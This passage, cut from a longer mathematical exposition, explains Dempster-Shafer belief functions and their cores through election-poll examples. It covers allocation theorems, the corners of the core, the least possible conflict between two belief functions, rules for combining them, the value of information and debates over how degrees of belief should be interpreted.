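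Now suppose that an amount L is left over even after the best possible placement. Let A start with all the states in the focal sets that have mass left over. Whenever a state in A holds mass from some focal set, add the other states in that set to A, and continue until there is nothing to add. Every state in A must be full, since otherwise a chain of moves would make room for some of the leftover mass. All the mass on A comes from focal sets inside A, because A has absorbed every set with mass there. These sets have total mass Bel(A), and the leftover mass L is part of it. The mass on A is therefore Bel(A) − L, and since A is full,

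p(A) = Bel(A) − L.

This is less than Bel(A), contrary to the assumption, so nothing was left over.

The argument also shows by how much an incompatible p fails. For the shares (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the best placement leaves 0.1 of the electorate unplaced, all of them "a or b" voters. The procedure gives A = {a, b}, where the shortfall is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If a count produced these shares, at least 10% of the electorate must have voted for someone outside the set they had named.

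In a poll with a finite number of voters, the theorem is a special case of the marriage theorem, which Philip Hall proved in 1935. Hall showed that people who each have a list of acceptable partners can all marry different partners if and only if every group of k people has at least k partners acceptable to someone in the group. Here the people are voters and the partners are completed ballot papers. If a group's answers together name the candidates in A, the ballots acceptable to someone in the group are those cast for candidates in A. Every member's answer lies inside A, so the group's share of the voters is at most Bel(A), and if p(A) ≥ Bel(A), there are enough ballots.

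The core contains some shares that no count of whole voters could produce exactly. In a town of ten voters, a share of 45% for a is compatible with the poll but would require 4.5 votes. The theorem allows a mass to split in any proportion. When m describes evidence about a single question instead of a population, there may be no voters to divide, and an allocation is then only a mathematical device for finding the members of the core.

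Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core*, use an equivalent property. A belief function is a weighted sum of Shapley's unanimity games, and the core of the game for a set B consists of all the probabilities that give B probability 1. Additivity of the core means that the core of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of these cores. In other words, p is compatible with Bel exactly when

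p = Σ m(B) q_B, summed over the focal sets B,

where each q_B is some probability with q_B(B) = 1. For the "a or b" voters, q_B contains the shares of that group that end up voting for a and for b. The pollster knows the weights m(B), and knows nothing about each q_B except that it stays within B.

### What goes wrong with negative weights

Chateauneuf and Jaffray asked in 1989 how much of this still holds for capacities that are not belief functions. Such a capacity v has some negative Möbius weights. One can still divide each weight among the states in its set, in non-negative fractions that sum to 1. A negative weight then lowers the totals of the states that share it.

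A probability dominates a capacity v if it is at least as large as v on every event. *Dominance of capacities by k-additive belief functions* (Miranda, Grabisch and Gil, 2006) restates the two main results on dominance. The first is that every probability dominating v comes from an allocation of v's Möbius weights, which Dempster and Shapley had both proved for belief functions only. The converse, that every allocation gives a dominating probability, holds only if v is a belief function.

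The newspaper's report that no candidate received more than half the votes illustrates the difference. Its lower bounds have weights of 0.5 on each pair and −0.5 on S. The shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) agree with the report, and one allocation produces them: the weight of ab goes to a, the weight of ac goes to c, the weight of bc goes 0.3 to b and 0.2 to c, and the weight of S goes to c, which leaves c with 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. But another allocation contradicts the report. If the weights of ab and ac go to a, and those of bc and S go to b, then a has 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and b has 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the shares are (1, 0, 0).

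The reason is clear from adding up an allocation over an event A. The weights of the sets inside A contribute exactly v(A), so

p(A) = v(A) + (what A receives from sets that lie partly inside it and partly outside).

For a belief function, the part in brackets cannot be negative. If some set B has a negative weight, then for any state x in B, an allocation can give all of B's weight to x and give the weights of all other sets that contain x and another state to states other than x. Then x receives v(x) + m(B), which is less than v(x), so this allocation does not dominate v. In the newspaper's case, it gives candidate a −1/2 of the votes.

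To prove that every dominating probability comes from an allocation, Chateauneuf and Jaffray used David Gale's theorem on transshipment, the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers through intermediate points. The suppliers are the sets with positive weights, and the intermediate points are the states. The customers are the states again, each state x with demand p(x), and the sets with negative weights, each with demand equal to the size of its weight. Goods can go from a positive set to any state in it, and from a state to any negative set that contains it. All the goods can reach customers if, for every event A, the supply from sets inside A is at most the demand that A can serve. The supply is v(A) plus the sizes of the negative weights on sets inside A. The demand is p(A) plus the sizes of the negative weights on sets that overlap with A. Since every non-empty set inside A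 also overlaps with A, p(A) ≥ v(A) is enough. This condition may be stronger than necessary, which is why some allocations produce probabilities that do not dominate v.

When some weights are negative, an allocation can fail to dominate v even if every allocation is a probability. The 1989 paper also showed that every allocation is a probability exactly when, for each state x, the weight of x plus all the negative weights on larger sets containing x is at least zero. Suppose the newspaper reports that each candidate received between 20% and 40%. The lower bounds are 0.2 for single candidates and 0.6 for pairs, so the weights are 0.2 on each single candidate, 0.2 on each pair and −0.2 on S. The condition holds because the sum for each candidate is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. But if the weights on ab and ac go to a, and those on bc and S go to b, the shares are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). These are possible shares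 in an election, but a's share exceeds the newspaper's limit of 40%.

Both of these faulty allocations treat the candidates inconsistently. Candidate a gets the whole weight of ab in preference to b, but b bears the whole negative weight of S. Sundberg and Wagner (1992), in *Characterizations of monotone and 2-monotone capacities*, studied a way of combining a capacity with a fixed probability p that rules this out. It divides every weight in the proportions that p gives:

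q(x) = Σ m(B) p(x)/p(B), summed over all B that contain x.

They proved that q dominates the capacity for every choice of p exactly when the capacity is monotone of order 2. The newspaper's lower bounds have this property. With equal proportions, for example, each candidate gets 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/3. So order 2 is enough if the proportions are the same for every set, but only a belief function guarantees domination if they may differ from set to set.

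### Why the bounds are exact

The core of a belief function is never empty. Every focal set contains at least one state, so its mass can always be allocated among its states, and by the easy half of Dempster's theorem the resulting probability lies in the core.

Some capacities have an empty core. If the newspaper had reported that none of the three candidates received more than 30% of the votes, every pair would have had at least 70%. The function that gives 0 to single candidates, 0.7 to pairs and 1 to S is a capacity, but no shares satisfy it, because three shares of at most 30% add up to at most 90%. Some empty cores are harder to detect. *Conditions on Upper and Lower Probabilities to Imply Probabilities* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1989) mentions an example by Peter Walley with seven states. For any two events with no state in common, the lower bound on their union is at least the sum of their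 lower bounds, and the upper bound on the union is at most the sum of their upper bounds. Yet no probability lies between the bounds.

For a belief function, Bel(A) is the smallest probability that any member of the core gives to A, and Pl(A) is the largest. Allocating the mass of every focal set that is not inside A to one of that set's states outside A gives a member of the core with p(A) = Bel(A). Allocating the mass of every focal set that overlaps A to one of that set's states in A gives a member with p(A) = Pl(A).

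Bounds can be satisfiable without being exact in this sense. Suppes and Zanotti give an example with four mutually exclusive events. Each event has a lower bound of 0, and for any two of them, the probability that one occurs is exactly 1/2. These conditions force each event to have a probability of 1/4, so the lower bound of 0 is correct but needlessly weak. Suppes and Zanotti proved that this cannot happen with a capacity that is monotone of order 2, as every belief function is.

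Since the bounds are exact, the core determines the belief function. Lorenzini, Petturiti and Vantaggi note in *Optimal Transport in Dempster-Shafer Theory and Choquet-Wasserstein Pseudo-Distances* that belief functions and their cores correspond one to one. A reader who knew every set of shares compatible with the poll could work out the guaranteed minimums, and from them the percentage of voters who gave each answer.

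Different events may need different members of the core to reach their lower bounds, as a and b do in the poll.

### The corners of the core

With three states, the possible probabilities form a triangle, and each inequality in the definition of the core cuts off a part of it. For the poll, the core is a pentagon. With more states, the core is a higher-dimensional body with flat sides, and its corners determine it because every other member is a weighted average of corners.

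The corners come from orderings of the states. List the states in some order, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and give each one the amount by which it raises the belief in the states listed so far:

p(x₁) = Bel(x₁), p(x₂) = Bel(x₁x₂) − Bel(x₁), and so on.

For the order a, b, c, candidate a gets 0.3, b gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and c gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The six possible orders give:

| Order | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
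| a, b, c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a, c, b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| b, c, a | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

There are only five corners because two orders give the same one. They differ in whether a or c comes first, which makes no difference when nobody answers "a or c".

Each of these corners is also an allocation. Adding xₖ to the list raises the list's belief by the mass of the focal sets whose last member to appear is xₖ, because those sets now lie inside the list for the first time. So each focal set's mass goes to whichever of its states comes last in the order. In the order a, b, c, the "a or b" voters choose b, and the "b or c" voters and the silent voters choose c.

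To see why there are no other corners, suppose the candidates are 60, 50 and 30 years old, and consider the average age of the candidate for whom people vote. The average is lowest if every voter chooses the youngest candidate in his or her answer:

0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 45.

The average is highest, at 57, if everyone chooses the oldest. Lorenzini and colleagues give a general formula for the lowest average of any quantity over the core, which is the sum, over all sets B, of m(B) times the smallest value of the quantity in B. The allocation with the lowest average age sends each set's mass to its youngest member, which comes last in the oldest-to-youngest order a, b, c. If all the ages are different, no other member of the core has an average that low. Any ordering is the ordering by age for some choice of ages, so every ordering gives a corner of the core.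 Every corner also uniquely minimizes some such average, so every corner comes from an ordering.

This description of the corners holds for all capacities of order 2, which Shapley called convex games. The newspaper's report that nobody received more than half the votes gives a triangle with corners (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Each corner comes from two orders.

Shapley's memorandum also shows that the centre of gravity of the corners, with each corner counted once for every ordering that gives it, is the value of the game, his proposal for a fair division of the winnings. For the poll, the average of the six rows is about 0.467 for a, 0.367 for b and 0.167 for c. In a random ordering, each member of a focal set is equally likely to come last, so averaging over all orderings divides each focal set's mass equally among its members. The result is the pignistic probability,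 which is always in the core but is only one of its many members.

The number of orderings grows very quickly with the number of states, reaching 3,628,800 for ten states. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses cores to describe the uncertainty of machine-learning classifiers. To avoid computing every ordering, it computes only two corners for each of the N possible classes, one from an ordering with that class first and one from an ordering with it last, so ten classes need 20 orderings. These corners give the exact lower and upper probability of each individual class, because a class has its lowest probability at one end of an ordering and its highest at the other. But the weighted averages of these corners may not fill the whole core, so the approximation can leave out some compatible probabilities.

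### Checking compatibility

The most direct way to check whether Bel is compatible with p is to test whether p(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A. This always holds for the empty set and S, which leaves 2^n − 2 inequalities to test.

Many of these comparisons may be unnecessary. Suppose p(A) is less than Bel(A), and let U be the union of the focal sets inside A. U has the same belief as A, and its probability is no greater, so p(U) is also less than Bel(U). It is therefore enough to check events that are unions of focal sets. In the poll, these are a, b, ab, bc and S, so four comparisons are enough:

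p(a) ≥ 0.3, p(b) ≥ 0.1, p(ab) ≥ 0.6 and p(bc) ≥ 0.3.

With many overlapping focal sets, there may still be too many unions to list. The allocation theorem avoids listing them by replacing all the inequalities with one flow problem. Each focal set's mass flows to the states in that set, and each state x can take at most p(x). Bel is compatible with p exactly when all the mass can flow through. With 20 states and 30 focal sets, there are at most 600 connections between sets and states, and standard maximum-flow algorithms solve problems of this size easily.

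The answer is also easy to verify. If Bel and p are compatible, the algorithm produces an allocation, and anyone can confirm that its rows and columns add up to the right masses and probabilities. If they are not, the leftover mass identifies an event A for which p(A) is less than Bel(A), and one comparison confirms it. This shortcut depends on non-negative weights. For the newspaper's bounds, finding an allocation would prove nothing, since (1, 0, 0) has one too. (Econometricians use the inequalities in a related form, for random sets, to test models against data.)

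### A weak condition

A belief function can be compatible with the true probability and still be uninformative. The vacuous belief function is compatible with every probability, because its mass can be distributed among the states in any proportions.

Between this extreme and a precise probability, the size of the core depends on how much mass lies on large sets. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which 0 has mass 1/3 and the set {0, 1} has mass 2/3. The compatible probabilities are all those that give at least 1/3 to 0. Moving mass from a focal set to a larger set that contains it never removes a probability from the core, because every allocation that was possible before is still possible. A pollster can therefore make incompatibility less likely by recording vaguer answers. If all the mass is on single states,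 Bel is a probability and is compatible only with itself. Any p in its core has p(A) ≥ Bel(A) and p(not A) ≥ Bel(not A). The left sides add up to 1, and so do the right sides, so both must be equalities.

Compatibility also concerns totals, so although an incompatible count proves that some answers were wrong, a compatible count does not prove that every answer was correct. For example, if the 10% of voters who said "b" all voted for a, and a third of those who said "a" voted for b, the errors would cancel out and the count could still be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

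Compatibility also doesn't rank the members of the core. The poll allows both an easy win for a and a win for c, and the five percentages don't make either result more probable than the other.

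## When two belief functions can share a true probability

A second pollster asks every voter in the town only whether they will vote for a. Everyone answers, and 45% say yes. A voter who says no has ruled out only a, so this poll, g, has masses m(a) = 0.45 and m(bc) = 0.55. Its core consists of all shares that give a exactly 45%.

Chateauneuf assumes that data may be imprecise but are never wrong, so the true shares belong to the core of each poll. All we can infer about them from the published percentages is that they lie in the intersection of the two cores. In the first poll, a and b together have at least 60% of the vote. Since a has 45%, the two polls together put b between 15% and the remaining 55%, and c between 0% and 40%. The first poll alone put b between 10% and 70%.

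In *Ambiguity reduction through new statistical data* (1999), Chateauneuf and Vergnaud describe a similar pair of surveys, adapted from Smets. Shortly before an election with five candidates, a second institute asks voters whether their choice belongs to a certain group of candidates. If both samples are representative, the surveys are compatible because the true shares lie in both cores. Real samples are only roughly representative, so two honestly conducted surveys can be narrowly incompatible. This problem doesn't arise in the town example because the pollsters there ask everyone.

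### Pairing the answers

If the pollsters had recorded names, they could tabulate how many voters gave each pair of answers. A joint mass is a similar table that gives a weight m(B, C) ≥ 0 to each pair of focal sets, with B from the first belief function and C from the second. The row totals are the first function's masses, and the column totals are the second's. Its conflict is the total weight on pairs whose sets share no state.

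A truthful voter cannot say "b" in the first poll and "yes" to a in the second, so the true table has no conflict. This determines most of its entries and leaves one unknown, t, the share of voters who said "a or b" in the first poll and "yes" in the second.

| First poll | "yes" to a | "no" to a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| b | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a or b | t | 0.2 − t | 0.2 |
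| b or c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| nothing | 0.15 − t | 0.05 + t | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.15.

Chateauneuf proved in 1994 that two belief functions are compatible exactly when some joint mass has no conflict. Suppose first that such a joint mass exists. We can give the weight of each pair (B, C) to any state that B and C share. This distributes the mass of each B and each C among its own states. The resulting probability comes from an allocation of both mass functions, so by the allocation theorem it lies in both cores.

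Conversely, suppose that p lies in both cores. By the same theorem, p comes from an allocation a₁(x, B) of the first function's masses and from an allocation a₂(x, C) of the second's. Draw a state x with probability p(x). Given x, draw a focal set B of the first function with probability a₁(x, B)/p(x) and, independently, a focal set C of the second with probability a₂(x, C)/p(x). The probability of drawing the pair (B, C) is

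m(B, C) = Σ a₁(x, B) a₂(x, C) / p(x), summed over all x in both B and C with p(x) > 0.

These weights have no conflict, because B and C both contain x. They also have the right totals. For a fixed x, the numbers a₂(x, C) sum to p(x), so the row for B sums to Σ a₁(x, B) = m₁(B). Likewise, the column for C sums to m₂(C). Independence is convenient but unnecessary here, since any other way of pairing the sets that contain x would also work.

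If a voter's two answers are B and C, the voter's choice lies in their intersection, B ∩ C. A joint mass without conflict therefore defines a combined belief function, which puts the weight of each pair on the intersection of its two sets. For the two polls, the combined masses are

m(a) = 0.45, m(b) = 0.3 − t, m(bc) = 0.25 + t.

The proof also shows that the intersection of the cores of m₁ and m₂ is the union of the cores of all their conflict-free combinations. If p lies in both cores, the weight that the construction puts on (B, C) comes from states in B ∩ C, so p lies in the core of the combination it produces. Conversely, any allocation of the combined masses is also an allocation of m₁ and of m₂, so every probability in the combination's core lies in both cores.

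According to Destercke and Dubois (2011), in *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, Chateauneuf concluded from this that the smallest probability any shared p gives to an event is the smallest belief in that event under any conflict-free combination. The belief in b is 0.3 − t, which is smallest when t = 0.15, giving the 15% found above. The combination with this t has masses of 0.45 on a, 0.15 on b and 0.40 on bc, and its core is the whole intersection.

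The theorem extends to three or more belief functions if the joint mass covers triples or longer lists of focal sets. Checking the belief functions in pairs is not enough. If three sources establish "a or b", "b or c" and "a or c" respectively, some state satisfies any two of these, but no state satisfies all three.

Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019), in *Several shades of conflict*, use a stricter condition. They call two belief functions from independent sources nonconflicting only if every focal set of one overlaps every focal set of the other. The two polls are compatible but fail this test, because "a" and "b or c" have no element in common.

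### The least possible conflict

Suppose the second pollster had instead found 80% for a, giving a poll h with masses m(a) = 0.8 and m(bc) = 0.2. This poll is incompatible with the first, in which a could get at most 70%. In the first poll, 30% of voters said "b" or "b or c", but in h only 20% said they would not vote for a, so at least 10% of the electorate must have contradicted themselves.

A formula gives this figure for any two belief functions. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (2003), proved that

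least possible conflict = the maximum over all events A of Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A).

For the first poll and h, the maximum is at A = bc, where it is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Exchanging the two functions gives the same maximum at the complementary event a, where the belief under h is 0.8 and the plausibility in the first poll is 0.7. The empty event always gives 0, so the maximum is never negative.

The conflict must be at least Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A), because the first function's focal sets inside A have total mass Bel₁(A) and can avoid conflict only when paired with focal sets of the second function that overlap A. Those sets have total mass Pl₂(A).

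The leftover-mass argument behind the allocation theorem, with the second function's focal sets in place of the states, also shows that some joint mass achieves the maximum. Let L be the mass left over after pairing as much as possible without conflict. Start a collection with the first function's focal sets that have mass left over, and let it grow by adding any whose mass is paired with a focal set of the second function that overlaps one already collected. Let A be the union of the collection. As before, no focal set of the second function that overlaps A has unpaired mass, so the collected sets have mass Pl₂(A) paired and L left over, for a total of Pl₂(A) + L. They all lie inside A, so this total is at most Bel₁(A), and L is at most Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A).

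Two belief functions are therefore compatible exactly when Bel₁(A) ≤ Pl₂(A) for every event A. This means that the belief either function assigns to an event is at most the plausibility the other assigns to it. If the second function is a probability p, then Pl₂ = p and the condition becomes p(A) ≥ Bel₁(A), which is the original definition of compatibility with a probability.

Under Chateauneuf's assumption, at least one of the data sets must be wrong when the least conflict is above zero, so there is nothing to combine. Cattaneo combines them anyway, by discarding the conflict and dividing the remaining masses by 1 minus the conflict. With the least conflict, the first poll and h leave 0.7 on a and 0.2 on sets without a. Dividing by 0.9 gives a about 77.8%, which is above the first poll's maximum and below the 80% in h, so the result is compatible with neither poll.

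Cattaneo keeps conflict low because conflict forces people to give up beliefs. If the conflict is k, the combined belief in A is at least (Bel₁(A) − k)/(1 − k), and the same holds for Bel₂, so combining without conflict never lowers a belief. The product m₁(B) m₂(C) is always one of the possible joint masses, but it often has conflict even when the two functions are compatible.

### An intersection that is not a core

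A single combination captures the whole intersection for the first poll and g, but this is not always possible. Suppose that in one poll half the voters rule out a and the other half rule out b, so the masses are 0.5 on bc and 0.5 on ac. In another poll of the same voters, half rule out c and half say nothing, so the masses are 0.5 on ab and 0.5 on S. The first of these polls limits a and b to half the vote each, and the second limits c to half. Together, these limits are equivalent to the newspaper's earlier report that no candidate received more than half the votes.

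The lower bounds in that report have a weight of −1/2 on S, so they do not form a belief function. If the intersection were the core of a belief function, these lower bounds would be that function, because a belief function's bounds are exact. The intersection is therefore not the core of any belief function. The newspaper's bounds can come from two sets of answers, but not from a single set.

The joint masses show what goes wrong. Every focal set of one poll overlaps with every focal set of the other, so no joint mass has any conflict. Let s be the share of voters who rule out a in one poll and c in the other, and who therefore vote for b. The combined masses are then

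m(a) = 0.5 − s, m(b) = s, m(ac) = s, m(bc) = 0.5 − s,

where s can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Candidate a can end up with no votes only if s = 0.5, and b only if s = 0. The two polls allow both results, but no value of s does. On a diagram, the newspaper's triangle of possible shares is a union of parallelograms, one for each s between 0 and 0.5, together with two of the triangle's sides for the extreme values.

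### Specialisation

A mass function is a specialisation of another if you can get it by moving the mass of each focal set to non-empty subsets of that set, possibly the set itself. If some of the silent voters decide to say "b or c", the new poll is a specialisation of the old one. Every conflict-free combination is a specialisation of both original functions, because the mass of each focal set B of one function moves to sets B ∩ C, where C is a focal set of the other.

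A specialisation never raises the plausibility of an event, so its core lies inside the original core. But one core can lie inside another without specialisation, as an example from Destercke and Dubois shows. Suppose that in one poll half the voters say "a" and half say nothing, which puts half the mass on S. In a second poll, half say "a or b" and half say "a or c". The first poll guarantees that a gets at least half the vote. The second guarantees only that b and c get at most half each, which must be true if a gets at least half. So the first core lies inside the second. Yet neither mass function is a specialisation of the other, because specialisation moves mass only to subsets, and mass on ab and ac cannot move to S, nor mass on a to ab or ac.

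Since one poll's core contains the other's, their intersection is the smaller core, and the poll with the larger core adds nothing to what is known about the totals. Yet no joint mass formed by combining the polls reproduces the more informative one. If s is the share of voters who say nothing in one poll and "a or c" in the other, the combined masses are 0.5 on a, 0.5 − s on ab and s on ac. This limits c to s and b to 0.5 − s, although the polls allow either of them to have half the vote. Choosing a value of s therefore adds information that neither pollster has.

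The two polls also show that people can disagree about which of two belief functions is more informative. The commonality of an event is the total mass of the focal sets that contain it. Commonality is higher when more mass lies on large sets, so a lower commonality can be a sign of better information. The commonality of bc is 0.5 in the poll with silent voters and 0 in the other poll. By this measure, the other poll is more informative, although it has the larger core.

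### Choosing a single combination

A family of combinations is awkward to store and to combine with further evidence, so several authors have proposed rules for choosing one. Most of these rules are based on the least commitment principle. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) states that if several belief functions satisfy the constraints, one should choose the least informative, if one exists. The rules differ in how they measure information and in which belief functions they consider.

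Cattaneo's rule first minimizes the conflict and then maximizes Σ m(A) log₂|A|, a measure of how much mass lies on large sets. For the first poll and g, the measure equals 0.25 + t, so the rule gives t = 0.15 and recovers the whole intersection. For the two polls that together limit everyone to half the vote, the measure equals 0.5 for every s, so all the combinations tie. One of Cattaneo's suggestions for ties is to take the centre of the tied solutions, here s = 0.25. This combination guarantees a and b at least 25% each, although the polls allow either to have no votes.

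Cattaneo's rule is idempotent, so combining a belief function with itself changes nothing. This is desirable if two sources may be repeating the same evidence. But no idempotent rule based on joint masses can also be associative, so the result of combining three or more functions can depend on the order. To see why, suppose that source 1 puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on S, and source 2 puts 0.6 on "not A" and 0.4 on S. Any combination of the two gives A and "not A" equal beliefs, so neither belief exceeds 0.5. If the rule were both idempotent and associative, combining this result with source 1 again would leave it unchanged. The belief in "not A" can stay the same only if this second step has no conflict. But without conflict, the belief in A cannot fall below source 1's 0.6, which contradicts the limit of 0.5. To avoid dependence on order, Cattaneo combines all the sources at once, with a joint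 mass for the whole list.

In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, Denœux (2007) stopped using joint masses and obtained the "cautious rule", which is both idempotent and associative. It is intended for overlapping evidence, such as the opinions of two experts who share some of their experience. The rule breaks each belief function into simple support functions and records a weight for each event, where a lower weight means stronger support. It then keeps the smaller of the two weights for each event. Some belief functions require weights above 1, which Smets interpreted as a "debt of belief" that must be canceled before one starts to believe in the event. The rule requires some mass on S, so it does not apply to poll g unless one first moves a little mass there. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) still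 lists it as the rule for sources that are reliable but not distinct.

Klein, Destercke and Colot (2017), in *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization*, also avoid using joint masses. One version of their method considers all mass functions whose plausibilities do not exceed those of either source, and picks the one whose plausibilities are closest to those of the vacuous belief function. Another version uses commonalities instead. The result is unique, but splitting a state into two can change it.

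An example that these authors share makes it possible to compare the rules. One source has masses of 0.3 on ab, 0.5 on bc and 0.2 on S. The other has 0.3 on b, 0.4 on bc and 0.3 on S, and its core lies inside the first source's core. The combined masses they report imply these limits:

| Method | b at least | a at most |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of the cores | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Klein and colleagues, plausibilities | 0.30 | 0.30 |
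| Klein and colleagues, commonalities | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Destercke and Dubois | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product of the masses | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Denœux's cautious rule | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The last row should alarm anyone who treats beliefs as bounds on a true probability. The cautious rule gives b a lower bound twice as high as the two sources do, and higher than the product, which assumes that the sources are independent. But Denœux follows Smets in treating beliefs as degrees of support with no true probability behind them, and on that view the rule need not match the intersection of the cores. The plausibility version of Klein and colleagues' method matches the intersection here because one core lies inside the other. It cannot match an intersection that is not itself a core. For the two polls that limit each candidate to half the vote, it puts 1/6 on each candidate and each pair, which gives every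 candidate at least a sixth of the votes.

The row for Destercke and Dubois comes from a rule that maximizes the expected number of states in the combined focal sets and allows conflict. They doubt that a cautious rule should always avoid conflict. In one of their examples, the states are the numbers 0 to 6. One source puts 0.5 on {1, 2} and 0.5 on {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, and the other puts 0.5 on {4} and 0.5 on {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The only conflict-free combination puts 0.5 on 2 and 0.5 on 4. This is an exact probability obtained from two vague sources, and they consider it too precise to be cautious. Their rule puts 0.5 on {2, 3, 4} and gives a conflict of 0.5.

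If the data are never wrong, the precise answer is correct. According to the two sources, {1, 2} and 4 each have probability at least 1/2, so each has probability exactly 1/2. The second source also rules out 1, so 2 has probability 1/2. The objection holds only if one of the sources may be unreliable, which Chateauneuf's assumption excludes.

### What a second poll is worth

Chateauneuf and Vergnaud keep the whole intersection of the two cores instead of choosing a combination, and ask what the new data are worth to a decision maker. They use a model by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a "maxmin" decision maker judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities and picks the option for which this is highest. The set is the core of the first belief function before the new data arrive, and the intersection afterwards.

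Suppose a bookmaker will draw a voter at random and offers two tickets that each pay 100 cents, one if the voter chose a and the other if the voter chose b or c. Each costs 45 cents, and nobody may buy more than one. Given only the first poll, either ticket may be worth as little as 30 cents, so a maxmin decision maker who counts utility in cents buys neither. Now suppose pollsters are about to ask everyone, in the second poll, whether they will vote for a. Whatever the result, one of the tickets will be worth at least 50 cents, for a profit of at least 5. If the result is g, the ticket on b or c is worth 55 cents, for a profit of 10.

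In Chateauneuf and Vergnaud's model, the decision maker knows in advance which focal sets the new data may have, but not their masses. The value of the information is the best guaranteed result after the least favourable data, minus the best guaranteed result without new data. It is 5 cents in the example. Chateauneuf and Vergnaud proved that it is never negative. Whatever the new data are, they can only remove probabilities from the set, so the lowest expected utility of each option stays the same or rises, and so does that of the best option. The proof requires the information to be about the probabilities themselves. Learning that a particular event has occurred can have a negative value for the same decision maker.

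Information is normally useful because it lets people change their choice, so someone with only one option should gain nothing from it in advance. Chateauneuf and Vergnaud proved that this holds, whatever that option is, exactly when each probability in the original core remains possible after at least one of the results the new data might have. Suppose, for instance, that every voter will have to answer "a" or "b" in the second poll, and the answers cannot be wrong. Then c will have no votes whatever the result, so the decision maker could have ruled c out before the poll began.

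## Bounds on a probability or strength of evidence

A belief function based on a poll can be compatible with the true vote shares, but many belief functions concern a single question, which has no such shares. Suppose a neighbour reports that a branch has fallen on a householder's car, and the householder judges the neighbour to be 80% reliable. If the neighbour is reliable, a branch has fallen. If not, the report is no evidence either way. The mass function therefore puts 0.8 on "fallen" and 0.2 on the set {fallen, not fallen}. The belief that a branch has fallen is 0.8 and its plausibility is 1. The belief that none has fallen is 0.

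This belief function is compatible with every probability that gives "fallen" at least 0.8. It is less clear that one of these is the true probability, because there is either a branch on the car or there isn't, and nobody has counted how often calls like this turn out to be true. Whether a true probability exists here depends on what a degree of belief measures, and the people who developed the theory have never agreed about that.

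### A partly known probability

Shafer recalls that in the 1960s Dempster described upper and lower probabilities as "bounds on degrees of knowledge". The lower probability of an event was the amount of probability that must belong to it, and the upper probability was the largest amount that might belong to it.

Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, describe a process that fits this reading exactly. S is divided into sets that have no states in common. One set is drawn at random, with known probabilities, and an unknown process then picks a state from it. Bel(A) and Pl(A) are the best bounds on the probability of A for anyone who knows only the probabilities of the sets. The poll is similar, except that its sets overlap. A random draw picks a voter, and with the voter an answer, and the voter then chooses a candidate. Jaffray's shopkeeper knows which televisions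 customers own but not which ones they will buy next, and Chateauneuf's pollsters know what voters have said but not how they will vote. In all these cases there is a true share, and the belief function gives limits for it.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg gave an argument for keeping the limits instead of settling on a single number between them. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, applies it to a coin of unknown bias. If a person who knows nothing about the bias gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats the tosses as independent, they must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. Such confidence is strange in someone who knows nothing about the bias. Setting limits of 0 and 1 on the chance of heads avoids this consequence.

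Another argument is that a number should correspond to something real. Klopotek (2017), in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, asks that the contents of an expert system match the real world and that its conclusions match the results of some real process. Beliefs unconnected to frequencies might still describe how people reason, but Klopotek knows of no experiment showing that they do. A computer that used such beliefs would tell us "what we have to think and not what we think". Compatibility with a true share meets Klopotek's demand, because counting the votes can show that a belief function was wrong.

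### A message in an unknown code

Shafer began from a different question, taking literally the nineteenth-century logician W. F. Donkin's statement that the theory of probability concerns how we should distribute our belief. He also admired the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, who thought that some propositions might have no numerical probability. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer says that he renamed Dempster's lower probabilities to stop people from reading them as bounds on probabilities. He was disappointed that people still read them that way.

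Reviewers of Shafer's 1976 book wanted to know what a degree of belief was, if it was not a bound on a probability. Bayesians could explain their probabilities as betting rates, and one reviewer, Peter Williams, asked for a comparable explanation. Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, replied that judging a probability means comparing one's evidence with a scale of standard examples. A Bayesian who gives an event a probability of 0.3 judges that the evidence supports it as strongly as knowing that a chance process produces it 30% of the time would. The Bayesian need not think that the event is actually a matter of chance.

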